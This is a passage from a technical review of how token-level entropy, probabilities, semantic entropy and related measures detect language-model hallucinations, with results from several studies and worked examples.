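|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 72.96 | 29.72 |
| Average −log p | 83.21 | 38.89 |
| Average entropy | 80.73 | 37.09 |
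| Maximum −log p | 87.51 | 35.88 |
| Maximum entropy | 85.75 | 32.43 |
| Best sampling-based check | 93.42 | 53.19 |

All four token scores beat guessing on both tasks, as expected from the argument. On the first task, guessing falls 27 points short of a perfect score; average −log p gains 10 of those points and maximum −log p gains 15. On the second task, guessing falls 70 points short, and the best token score gains 9. Some of the success on the first task may therefore come from recognizing passages that are wrong throughout, which is easier than finding the wrong sentence in a passage that is partly right.

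Entropy did slightly worse than the probability of the chosen token, but the comparison is unfair because the GPT-3 service returned probabilities for only the top five tokens at each position. Manakul and colleagues also used LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta, to compute probabilities for the passages GPT-3 had written. With LLaMA's full distribution, average entropy did better, scoring 80.80 against 75.43 for average −log p.

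Another model's probabilities were generally a poor substitute for GPT-3's own. LLaMA's −log p scores were close to chance on the first task, and two other open models, GPT-NeoX and OPT-30B, did no better. When the researchers ranked whole passages by LLaMA's maximum −log p, the correlation with the annotators' ratings was −0.23, so passages with higher scores tended to be rated more accurate, not less. A model can assign a common word a low probability just because a different phrasing was more likely under that model. Vashurin and colleagues criticize this kind of test for that reason.

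The experiment used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions, rather than a base model. Most of the models in later tests are also post-trained.

### Comparing a statement with repeated samples

The best check in the table doesn't use token probabilities at all. It relies on the idea that a model which has learned a fact will state it consistently, while a model that is guessing will give different answers each time. The procedure has three steps:

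1. GPT-3 writes the passage at temperature zero, then writes 20 more passages from the same prompt at temperature 1.
2. For each sentence in the original passage, ChatGPT judges whether each of the 20 samples supports it.
3. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and an unclear reply as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average.

If 5 of the 20 samples support a sentence and the other 15 do not, its score is 0.75.

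Like the uncertainty score Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues used for biographies, this check measures flatness indirectly and ignores differences in wording, as long as the judge recognizes that two sentences agree. Semantic entropy uses repeated samples in a similar way.

Versions that needed less computation also worked. Replacing ChatGPT with a small classifier trained to recognize contradictions gave a score of 92.50. Scoring each sentence by its rarest word across the samples gave 85.63, a little below maximum −log p. Using 4 samples instead of 20 lowered the correlation with the annotators' ratings of whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76.

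Manakul and colleagues also replaced GPT-3's samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The score for finding sentences with any error rose only from 93.42 to 93.59, while the score for picking out invented sentences in an otherwise sound passage rose from 53.19 to 65.26. The samples were thus almost as useful as the Wikipedia paragraph for the first task, but much less useful for the second.

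### Short factual answers

In a short answer, most of the tokens express the fact itself, so less of the entropy comes from wording. Gabriel and Wang, in *The First Token Knows* (2026), went further and used only the first token of the answer, skipping punctuation and lead-ins such as "Answer:". They kept the 100 most probable tokens, rescaled their probabilities to add up to one, and computed

confidence = 1 − H / log 100

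The result is 1 if a single token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. An even split between two tokens gives 0.85.

In a test of three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, the average AUROC was 0.875 on 1,000 questions from PopQA and 0.764 on 1,000 from TriviaQA.

For comparison, they sampled ten more answers to each question and measured how many had the same meaning as the original. This gave AUROCs of 0.839 and 0.748, but needed eleven generations per question instead of one. Combining the two scores raised AUROC by only about 0.02 over first-token confidence alone. On short answers, repeated sampling seems to add little information beyond first-token confidence.

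The PopQA figure may overstate how well the method works. PopQA mixes questions about different relations, such as a person's occupation and a film's director, and some relations are harder than others. As with the months and countries of birth, entropy can have a high pooled AUROC partly because it separates harder relations from easier ones, even if it is less useful for comparing two answers about the same relation.

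### Claims in longer text

Detection scores are much lower when the model writes freely and the detector has to find the false parts. Vashurin and colleagues had chat models write biographies of 100 famous people. GPT-4 split the biographies into claims and judged whether each was true. The researchers then gave each claim an uncertainty score based on its tokens.

When Mistral 7B wrote in English, 20.5% of its 2,499 claims were unsupported. The AUROC for detecting those claims was 0.65 using the combined probability of a claim's tokens and 0.64 using their maximum entropy. Maximum entropy was no better than guessing for a Russian model (0.49) and a Chinese one (0.52). Claim-conditioned probability, the ratio meant to exclude uncertainty about wording and topic, did better in every case, scoring 0.74 for Mistral.

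In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) looked at even smaller units. Their dataset, HalluEntity, divides 157 ChatGPT biographies into 18,785 "entities", which can be names, dates, phrases or single words. For example, in "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", the date is true and the place is false. GPT-4o proposed true or false labels based on an existing set of checked facts, and the researchers corrected them by hand. About 15% of the entities were false.

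Llama 3 8B's token probability and entropy both had an AUROC of only 0.57. Their areas under the precision-recall curve were 0.17 and 0.18, respectively, barely above the 0.15 expected from guessing. At the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall, entropy flagged roughly three-quarters of the text. It caught 86% of the false entities, but only 17% of the entities it flagged were false.

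The researchers repeated the test with 16 other models, and size made little difference. Llama 3 70B had an entropy AUROC of 0.57, the same as the 8B version. The highest score, 0.66, came from phi-2, which has only 2.7 billion parameters.

Two features of HalluEntity probably lower these scores. ChatGPT wrote the biographies but the probabilities came from other models, the same arrangement that worked badly for Manakul and colleagues. The dataset also counts neutral words such as "in" and "he" as true entities, so a detector loses points whenever a model spreads its probability across several neutral words.

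Focus, the best method in the comparison, reached 0.78. It scores only keywords such as names and numbers, adjusts for how common each word is, and adds some of the uncertainty from earlier tokens that the model attends to. Scoring only keywords explains part of its advantage, because names and numbers were false more often than other words. It also flagged many correct keywords, including the film title "A Bronx Tale".

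### Where the uncertainty appears

A false statement usually spans several tokens, but the uncertainty may appear at only one of them. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured this with RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which annotators marked the exact stretches of text that were wrong. They recomputed token probabilities with the four chat models that had written the responses, then compared the tokens at each position in a wrong stretch with tokens from the rest of the text.

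Entropy had an AUROC close to 0.8 for the first wrong token in all four models, but only slightly above 0.5 for the later tokens in the same error. Errors typically lasted six to eight tokens, so entropy barely distinguished most of the tokens in an error from ordinary text.

Each token's distribution depends on the tokens before it, so it can be sharp even when the model is continuing an error. Suppose a model hasn't learned which club an obscure footballer joined, and it wrongly writes "he joined Juventus, the Turin club". The distribution may have been flat just before "Juventus", with many clubs possible. Once the model has written that name, "the Turin club" is easy to predict because it is true of Juventus. Those later tokens are false only as part of the footballer's biography.

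When Snel and Oh calculated AUROC separately for each response, the score for the first wrong token varied widely, which these averages don't show. RAGTruth's labels are also based on a supplied document, so not all of its errors are false claims about the world. Still, the pattern fits Gabriel and Wang's good results with the first token of a short answer.

Position within the sentence also matters. In HalluEntity, 9% of the first six words of a sentence were false, compared with 36% of the last six. But models were least certain at the start of a sentence, where many topics are possible, and grew more confident as the sentence narrowed the options. As a result, the detector raised more false alarms at the beginning and missed more errors at the end.

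An early error can shape the rest of a passage. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that gave a historical figure the wrong profession and then made up a life story to match. Repeated samples gave similar stories, so a check based on agreement between samples would have missed the error. But when the researchers asked about the profession on its own, the model gave inconsistent answers.

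Token uncertainty may predict errors better when a model is asked about each claim separately, without the text that led up to it. Fan and colleagues tested this on biographies written by five open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They had each model turn its claims into short questions and answer them in a fresh session, then measured the uncertainty of those answers from their token probabilities. The average detection score was 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the maximum token entropy of the claim in its original context. Detection improved for four of the five models but got slightly worse for Llama 3.3. Agreement between whole biographies scored higher than either method, at 0.85, so passages that are consistent but false did not dominate this test.

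### What averaging loses

Averaging entropy over a phrase can hide one uncertain token, as with the year in the sentence about the bridge, and can even make a false phrase look safer than a true one. For example, a false phrase of seven tokens might have an entropy of 3 bits at the first token and 0.5 bits at each of the others, for an average of 0.86 bits. A true phrase would look more suspect if it had a steady 0.9 bits per token because the model could have worded it in several ways.

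Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, tried to recover some of the information that the average discards. They tested ten chat models on eight question sets, including trivia, biomedical questions, reading comprehension and school mathematics. Each of the 80 experiments had 500 answers, and a smaller GPT-4.1 model judged which were wrong.

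In 72 of the 80 experiments, token entropies differed significantly between right and wrong answers, but the differences were small. In the median experiment, the share of tokens above any given entropy differed by at most 10 percentage points. Shifting the two groups to have the same average still left a statistically significant difference in the shape of their distributions in all 80 experiments, so average entropy does not capture the whole difference between right and wrong answers.

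Their Calibrated Entropy Score combines an answer's average entropy with its maximum:

CES = √(F(average) × F(maximum))

F(x) is the share of tokens in the reference answers that have an entropy of x or less. If an answer's average token entropy is higher than that of 70% of the reference tokens, and its maximum is higher than that of 98%, its score is √(0.70 × 0.98), or 0.83. The reference answers can be ones already judged correct or, if nobody has checked them, all available answers. The two versions performed almost identically.

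In practice, the unchecked version improved AUROC over average −log p by only about 0.005 on average for each model. Its AUROC across the eight question sets ranged from 0.57 to 0.79 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.62 to 0.74 for GPT-4o mini. The researchers also used the same answers to build the reference distribution and to test the score, which could make the score look slightly better than it is.

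The score was competitive with methods that require more computation. It beat SelfCheckGPT in 80% of the experiments, the reverse of the result on GPT-3's long passages, probably because these texts were mostly short answers. However, Villani and colleagues warn that their score becomes weak below about ten tokens, because so few entropies provide little information about a distribution. Gabriel and Wang found that a single token can still be informative in a short answer if it is the one where the model chooses the answer.

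### Effects of answer length

Vashurin and colleagues tested how well detectors perform on outputs of different lengths, using two base models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. They scored each detector by its prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality of the outputs improves as the most uncertain ones are discarded. A score of 0 is no better than discarding outputs at random, and 1 means the detector discards them in the best possible order. The last column of the table uses one of their measures of agreement between samples.

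| Output length (characters) | Probability of whole output | Average token entropy | Agreement between samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.63 |

For very short outputs, the probability of the whole output did better than agreement between samples. Both token scores did worse as outputs grew longer, while agreement between samples continued to do well. Length may not be the only cause, because it varies with the task. The shortest outputs include answers to multiple-choice questions, while the longer ones include translations, summaries and worked solutions to math problems, whose quality depends on more than factual accuracy.

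Length can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose 5% of tokens have an entropy above 3 bits, whether or not the answer is true. A 10-token answer then has a 40% chance of containing at least one such token, and a 40-token answer has an 87% chance. Maximum entropy will therefore tend to be higher for longer answers. If wrong answers also tend to be longer, maximum entropy will seem to detect errors even though it contains no information about truth beyond length. Adding up −log p over an answer has the same problem.

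Wrong answers tended to be longer in Gabriel and Wang's experiments, so they checked whether first-token confidence was merely tracking answer length. The correlation between confidence and length ranged from −0.11 to −0.25. After they controlled for correctness, it almost vanished on PopQA but remained at about −0.18 for two of the three models on TriviaQA. Length therefore explains little of their result. Villani and colleagues tested answer length alone as a detector, and their entropy score beat it in 85% of the experiments.

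### Typical scores

Most AUROC figures for simple token scores fall between 0.55 and 0.8. The table shows each test's range across models, languages or question sets.

| Test | Task | Score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabriel and Wang | Short answers, PopQA | First-token entropy | 0.84–0.90 |
| Gabriel and Wang | Short answers, TriviaQA | First-token entropy | 0.73–0.79 |
| Villani and colleagues | Eight question sets, two of the models | Average −log p | 0.57–0.78 |
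| Vashurin and colleagues | Claims in biographies, four languages | Maximum entropy | 0.49–0.64 |
| Yeh and colleagues | Entities in biographies by another model | Entropy | 0.54–0.66 |

Even on short answers, the results vary with the questions. Llama 3 8B's average −log p had an AUROC of 0.78 on simple arithmetic problems but 0.57 on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google. The tested models are also far behind the current best. The most capable belong to the GPT-4.1 family, and many have fewer than 10 billion parameters. The range of results could be different for newer models.

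An AUROC of 0.65 is well above chance but makes for a weak detector. If the scores of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 10% of the true claims would catch only about 23% of the false ones. In 1,000 claims with the same error rate as Mistral's biographies, it would flag 47 of the 205 false claims and 80 true ones. With an AUROC of 0.875, the PopQA average, a threshold set the same way would catch about 130 of the false claims for the same 80 false alarms.

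## When is a flat distribution harmless?

Entropy-based detectors raise many false alarms because a text can often continue in several acceptable ways, and the model spreads its probability over them even if it has learned all the relevant facts.

### Causes of false alarms

The simplest harmless case is a distribution that is flat because the model could word the same answer in several ways. When a user asks for the capital of France, a model may divide its probability between "Paris", "It's" and "The" as the first token. All three can lead to the same correct answer, so the entropy at that position doesn't measure whether the model knows the capital.

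A question can also have several true answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of naming an animal that lives in the desert. If a model spreads its probability evenly over N correct answers, each has probability 1/N and a −log p of log N. For 16 desert animals, −log p is 4 bits, nearly as high as for 20 equally likely professions, even though every answer is true.

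A flat distribution can be harmless at the start of a sentence, where many next words are acceptable. After "She grew up in Leeds." a biography might turn to her parents, her school or her first job. *REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this kind of position with one where the model has to name a film's screenwriter. The two distributions look alike in the paper's illustration, even though many words could start the next sentence and only a few names are correct.

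Finally, the question may be ambiguous. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" The answer is "anagram" if the user means a word game and "dyslexia" if the user means a learning disability. A model that has learned both facts could still split its probability between the two answers.

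Manakul and colleagues used "John Smith is a _" to illustrate missing knowledge, but the sentence is ambiguous too, because many people have that name. Suppose the training text describes 20 John Smiths equally often, each with a different profession, and the model has learned all 20 professions. The sentence doesn't indicate which man it is about, so the best prediction gives each profession 5%. The entropy is 4.32 bits, the same as for a model that has learned nothing about these men and assigns equal probability to the same 20 professions.

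This kind of flatness can still cause errors. If the reader has a particular John Smith in mind, a profession drawn at random will be wrong 95% of the time. But the model can fix this by asking which John Smith the reader means, whereas a model with no information about him would need to look him up.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge and aleatoric when the question or task itself leaves the answer open. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with "Who won the championship in 2024?", which doesn't specify which championship, and epistemic uncertainty with a clear question about an obscure fact. A model can know the answer to a question and still vary its responses, as *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out.

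A single next-token distribution can't show which kind of uncertainty is present. The two models in the John Smith example produce the same probabilities, so any formula that uses only those probabilities gives them the same score. Telling the two cases apart requires more information, such as how the distribution changes when someone clarifies the question.

If Y is the answer and Z is the intended meaning of the question, the entropy splits into two parts:

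H(Y) = H(Y | Z) + I(Y; Z)

H(Y | Z) is the average entropy that remains once the meaning is clear. The mutual information, I(Y; Z), is how much clarification reduces the entropy. For the model that has learned all 20 professions, identifying the right John Smith by his date of birth would lower the entropy from 4.32 bits to zero, so all the uncertainty came from the question. For the model that has learned nothing about them, the entropy would stay at 4.32 bits.

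The formula is less reliable as a measure of ambiguity. The name is equally ambiguous in both cases, but the second model's answers don't change with clarification, so its I(Y; Z) is zero. *From Answers to Interpretations* criticizes methods that infer ambiguity from a model's answers, because the result also depends on what the model knows. It proposes generating possible interpretations of a question and measuring how much they vary, without answering any of them. The best versions had the highest AUROC for detecting ambiguity and used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens than answer-based methods.

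### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, address the problem of wording by computing entropy over meanings. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, for example ten.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. A smaller model checks whether each answer in a pair entails the other, meaning that if one is true, the other must be true as well.
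3. Add up the probabilities in each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

The entailment has to hold in both directions. "He was born in Lyon" entails "He was born in France", but the reverse is not true, so the two answers stay in separate groups. The check also takes the question into account, because "Paris" is not a statement on its own.

Suppose a model gives ten answers to the question about France's capital:

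| Answer | Share of samples | Share of its group |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| "It's Paris" | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| "The capital is Paris" | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| "Rome" | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If every wording counts separately, the entropy is

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.69 bits

Three of the wordings have the same meaning, so they form one group. The semantic entropy is

0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits

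Only the disagreement between Paris and Rome remains. The example counts samples instead of using the model's probabilities. This variant also works for models whose probabilities are unavailable.

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of base models from Meta. With the largest model they used (30 billion parameters), semantic entropy predicted errors on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.83, better than entropy over exact wordings. The model's ten answers to a question had an average of 3.9 different meanings when it was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79.

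*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) extended the tests to six chat models and five question sets. The models answered in full sentences, which leaves more room for differences in wording. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning. In one case, Llama 2 70B repeatedly answered that refineries and power plants belong to the industrial sector of construction, but it worded the answer differently each time, and only ordinary entropy flagged it.

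They also adapted the method to biographies that GPT-4 wrote about 21 people. They split the biographies into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. The questions fix the topic, whereas a resampled sentence might be about the person's family instead of their profession. The resulting scores had a higher AUROC than two methods that ask the model whether its own claim is true.

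Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For example, when they asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. This definition excludes errors that a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions it learned from its training data. Their AUROC figures still count those errors, and so may understate how well the method detects confabulations.

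Semantic entropy doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, as its developers acknowledge. Sixteen equally likely correct answers, each naming a different desert animal, would form 16 groups, and the semantic entropy would still be 4 bits. Grouping can also be too strict. Llama 2 70B dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The algorithm put these in separate groups, so a correct answer looked uncertain.

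The advantage of semantic entropy over simpler scores also depends on the test. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) compared methods on five open models and three question sets. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.618, while the −log p of the most probable answer reached 0.715. One possible reason is that the paper used diverse beam search, which makes the answers differ from each other, whereas Kuhn and colleagues' formula assumes that the answers come from the model's own distribution.

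### Claim-conditioned probability

Fadeeva and colleagues developed claim-conditioned probability, a ratio that removes differences in wording without sampling more answers. An alternative counts as agreeing with the chosen word if substituting it produces text that entails the original. Unlike semantic entropy, the method checks entailment in only this direction, so the ratio depends on which word the software picks.

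Suppose that after "She studied" a model gives 0.45 to "art", 0.35 to "painting", 0.05 to "law" and 0.15 to "in". The method ignores "in" because it starts a different type of claim. If the software picks "art", the alternative "painting" entails "art" and "law" contradicts it, so the ratio is 0.80 / 0.85, or 0.94. If the software picks "painting", the alternative "art" does not entail "painting", since she might have studied sculpture. The method then also ignores "art", and the ratio is 0.35 / 0.40, or 0.88.

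Fadeeva and colleagues score a whole claim by multiplying the ratios of its words and subtracting the result from 1. Function words such as "the" get a ratio of 1, so uncertainty about them doesn't affect the score. In a biography of Madonna, the method highlighted an incorrect number of Grammy awards, while a score based on plain probability highlighted a correct claim.

Fadeeva and colleagues report improvements over simpler scores for seven models and four languages. In a human evaluation, their method was competitive with a fact-checking tool that uses outside sources. But the method can raise a false alarm when several answers are true. If a woman has two sisters and the model gives each sister's name a probability of 0.5 after "Her sister is", the classifier may treat the names as contradictory. The ratio would then be 0.5 for either name, although both are right.

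### Estimating what an ideal model would not know

Chang and colleagues estimate the entropy an ideal model would have at each position. Larger models usually have lower entropy than smaller ones trained on the same text. If the entropy at a position falls steeply as model size increases, a better model could probably predict the next token, but if the entropy hardly changes, the text probably allows many continuations.

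They used Pythia, a family of base models that share the same training text. The method works as follows:

1. Run Pythia models of several sizes on text from Wikipedia and the web, and record their entropy at every position.
2. Train a network with only 70 million parameters to predict, from the preceding text, a curve that relates entropy to model size.
3. Read off the value that the curve approaches as size goes to infinity. This is the estimated inherent uncertainty.
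4. Subtract this value from the curve's prediction for the model in use. The difference, called the residual entropy, is the estimated risk of hallucination.

With invented numbers, the screenwriter's name and the start of a sentence might compare like this:

| Position | Small model | Medium model | Large model | Limit | Residual for the large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenwriter's name | 5.0 bits | 4.0 bits | 3.0 bits | 0.5 bits | 2.5 bits |
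| Start of a sentence | 3.2 bits | 3.1 bits | 3.0 bits | 2.9 bits | 0.1 bits |

The large model's entropy is 3 bits in both rows, so entropy alone could not distinguish them.

Chang and colleagues used the residual to adjust nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens. Their version allows fewer tokens where the residual is high and more where it is low. With Pythia 6.9B, its text was more factual than that of ordinary nucleus sampling at the same level of diversity. A simpler rule, which allowed fewer tokens wherever the model's own entropy was high, did worse. Some of this difference came from the small network's smoother predictions, but leaving out the estimate of inherent uncertainty also hurt performance.

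Adding the residual to perplexity improved detection only slightly. On three sets of true and false text, it raised the average of several accuracy and precision-recall scores from 0.444 to 0.454.

The estimates are rough. A network with 70 million parameters can't store how many screenwriters each film has, but it can learn that entropy should be high at the start of a clause and low where a specific name belongs. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that even an infinitely large model might not be ideal, because its training text is limited. If that text never gives an unfamiliar person's birthday, making the model larger won't help it predict the date. The entropy would stay high at every size, and an accurate extrapolation would wrongly count the missing knowledge as inherent uncertainty.

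### Tests on questions with several true answers

*MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) contains 2,042 questions that ask for a complete list, such as the judges in the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*. Yang, Yoo and Lee compared these with questions that have one answer, using the distribution at the first token of each answer. On questions about world knowledge, the AUROC of entropy fell from 0.72 for single answers to 0.64 for lists with Qwen1.5 7B, but stayed at 0.69 with Mistral 7B.

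Yang and colleagues conclude that entropy remains useful when several answers are true, because models still tend to concentrate probability on a few tokens. However, the two sets contained different questions, so differences in difficulty may have affected the comparison.

Goloburda and colleagues controlled for this by writing three versions of each of 539 questions. One version has a single correct answer. Another accepts any of several answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out a detail that the model needs to answer. They tested 16 uncertainty measures on five chat models. The table shows the average prediction rejection ratio for three of the measures (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

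| Measure | One true answer | Several true answers | One true answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Average token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |

All 16 measures were worse at detecting errors when a question had several true answers. Correct answers to these questions had higher uncertainty than correct answers to questions with only one true answer, so they were harder to distinguish from errors. Semantic entropy's performance fell about as much as that of the token scores, as expected, since it merges different wordings of the same answer but not different answers.

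### Tests on ambiguous questions

In this experiment, the models almost never asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous. They usually picked one interpretation and answered it with less uncertainty than when they got a clear question wrong, so an ambiguous question doesn't always produce a flat distribution. The test counted every answer to an ambiguous question as an error unless the model asked for clarification. The lower scores in the last column therefore don't show that the measures missed false statements.

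Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion than Yang and colleagues. According to Staliūnaitė and colleagues' summary, Tomov and colleagues proved that measures based on agreement between samples or between copies of a model are guaranteed to track missing knowledge only when the question itself leaves no uncertainty. In their experiments on ambiguous questions, these measures performed close to chance. The two papers may conflict less than they seem to, because Yang and colleagues tested whether uncertainty predicts wrong answers, while the proof concerns whether it tracks missing knowledge.

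Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that the error rate rose strongly with semantic entropy on clear questions but changed much less on ambiguous ones. One ambiguous question, "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?", has two accepted answers, 256 in total or 21 before the difficulty stops rising. A predictor trained on semantic entropy gave a 73.8% chance of error on this question. When the researchers added an estimate of the question's ambiguity, the predicted chance of error fell to nearly zero.

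The same addition helped across whole datasets. For Qwen3-14B, it raised semantic entropy's prediction rejection ratio from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA, which includes many ambiguous questions, and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tuned their predictors on the same questions used for the final scores. When they replaced the estimates with yes-or-no ambiguity labels, from human annotators for AmbigQA and from a language model for TriviaQA, the ratios rose only to 0.471 and 0.673. The estimates therefore probably contained information about errors beyond whether a question was ambiguous.

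Ambiguity was also hard to detect. The estimates identified ambiguous questions with an AUROC of about 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA. The estimated probability of ambiguity was 53% for the Pac-Man question and 44% for a question about how many lines a sonnet has.

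## Why are models sometimes sure of a wrong answer?

Missing knowledge is only one cause of false statements. A model can also repeat a falsehood that was common in its training text, give an answer that belongs to a different question about the same person, or misstate a fact that it states correctly in response to other prompts. Each of these can produce a peak at the wrong answer, and in that case a detector that looks for flat distributions will miss the error.

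### Falsehoods in the training text

Suppose 100 training documents answer the same question, 90 with a popular misconception and 10 correctly. The model minimizes its loss by matching these shares, so it should assign a probability of 90% to the false answer and 10% to the true one. The entropy is only 0.47 bits. These probabilities are calibrated for predicting what a document will say, but they make the model badly overconfident in the false answer. Greedy decoding gives the wrong answer every time, and sampling gives it nine times out of ten.

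More training text doesn't make a model more accurate if the proportions of right and wrong answers stay the same. With 10,000 documents in those proportions, the model would learn the same distribution more reliably. Frequent mentions of a fact therefore make the model's answer more likely to be correct only if most of those mentions are right.

The best-known test of learned falsehoods is TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2022. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful, as we would expect if larger models learn common misconceptions better. Those models are now old, and the main score counts true answers without measuring the model's confidence.

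False statements in the prompt can have a similar effect. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, took 3,000 questions with supporting passages and had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the passages to include plausible errors. They sampled 15 answers to each question from three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The altered passages often turned mostly correct answers into mostly wrong ones, while the models' uncertainty stayed low. In one example, the prompt includes the claim that "Oliver Trump" won the 2024 US presidential election, and Qwen2.5 7B repeats the name.

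This is a risk for systems that search the web before answering. But the uncertainty measure in this comparison uses the model's raw scores instead of its probabilities and covers only the most certain tokens in each response, so it doesn't directly measure how peaked the distribution was at the false name.

### Errors from real associations

Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", because the training text often mentions him together with that city. Cheang and colleagues call this an associated hallucination, in which the model relies on something it has learned about the subject but gives a false answer. The same association can also produce a correct answer. Their example is that Obama studied in Chicago, but this is a similar mistake, since he taught law there and studied elsewhere. In an unassociated hallucination,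 the subject has little influence on the answer. For example, a model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston might say she was born in Portland.

The Obama example is only an illustration. In the experiment, two base models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, used greedy decoding to answer 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth.

To sort the wrong answers, the researchers blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the next-token distribution changed. If P is the original distribution, Q is the one after blocking, and M is the average of the two, the change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

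JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 bit if they have no tokens in common. For example, suppose a model gives "George" a 90% probability as the name of someone's father, and treat all other names as a single option. If blocking the subject lowers "George" to 10%, the result is 0.53 bits. If "George" only falls to 80%, the result is about 0.01 bits, which suggests that the answer came mostly from the wording of the prompt.

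An error counts as associated if its divergence is above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

| Answers | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's. These shares depend on the cutoff, which is the average reliance on the subject among correct answers. Many correct answers must also fall below that average, so an error just below it may rely on the subject as much as an ordinary correct answer does.

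Inside the network, associated errors looked much like factual recall. Corrupting the model's representation of the subject strongly changed its predictions for both correct answers and associated errors, but had much less effect on unassociated errors. The researchers also compared the final token's representation across prompts. By layer 25 of Llama, the average similarity was about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but about 0.5 among unassociated errors, as we would expect if unassociated errors are mostly base-rate guesses.

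The model's distributions also had low entropy for both correct answers and associated errors, but much higher entropy for unassociated errors, for example because the model spread its probability over many possible names for someone's father. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers sorted the errors, which tends to put flat distributions in the unassociated group. If a model spreads its probability over the same common names with and without access to the subject, the divergence between the two distributions is small, and the error counts as unassociated.

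### Detecting associated errors

Cheang and colleagues then tested how well several signals separate each type of error from correct answers. The table shows the AUROC.

| Signal | Unassociated, Llama | Associated, Llama | Unassociated, Mistral | Associated, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
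| Agreement among five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Classifier trained on the final token's representation | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |

The probability of the answer was a good signal of unassociated errors but was no better than guessing for associated ones. Sampling several answers or training a classifier on the model's internal representations helped a little, but both methods still detected associated errors far less reliably than unassociated ones.

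The AUROC for all errors is the weighted average of the figures for the two types. With Llama's counts, that is

0.16 × 0.49 + 0.84 × 0.86 = 0.80

This would look like a good result for a simple score, although the score contains no useful information about one error in six.

Associated errors were also most common in answers about the most popular people, which should be safe according to the argument from flat distributions. Among the least popular people, measured by page views, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Among the most popular, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%. The total error rate fell from 95% to 48%, but the share of errors that were associated rose from about 1% to 29%. Even if a detector removed every unassociated error about the most popular people, 21% of the remaining answers would be false.

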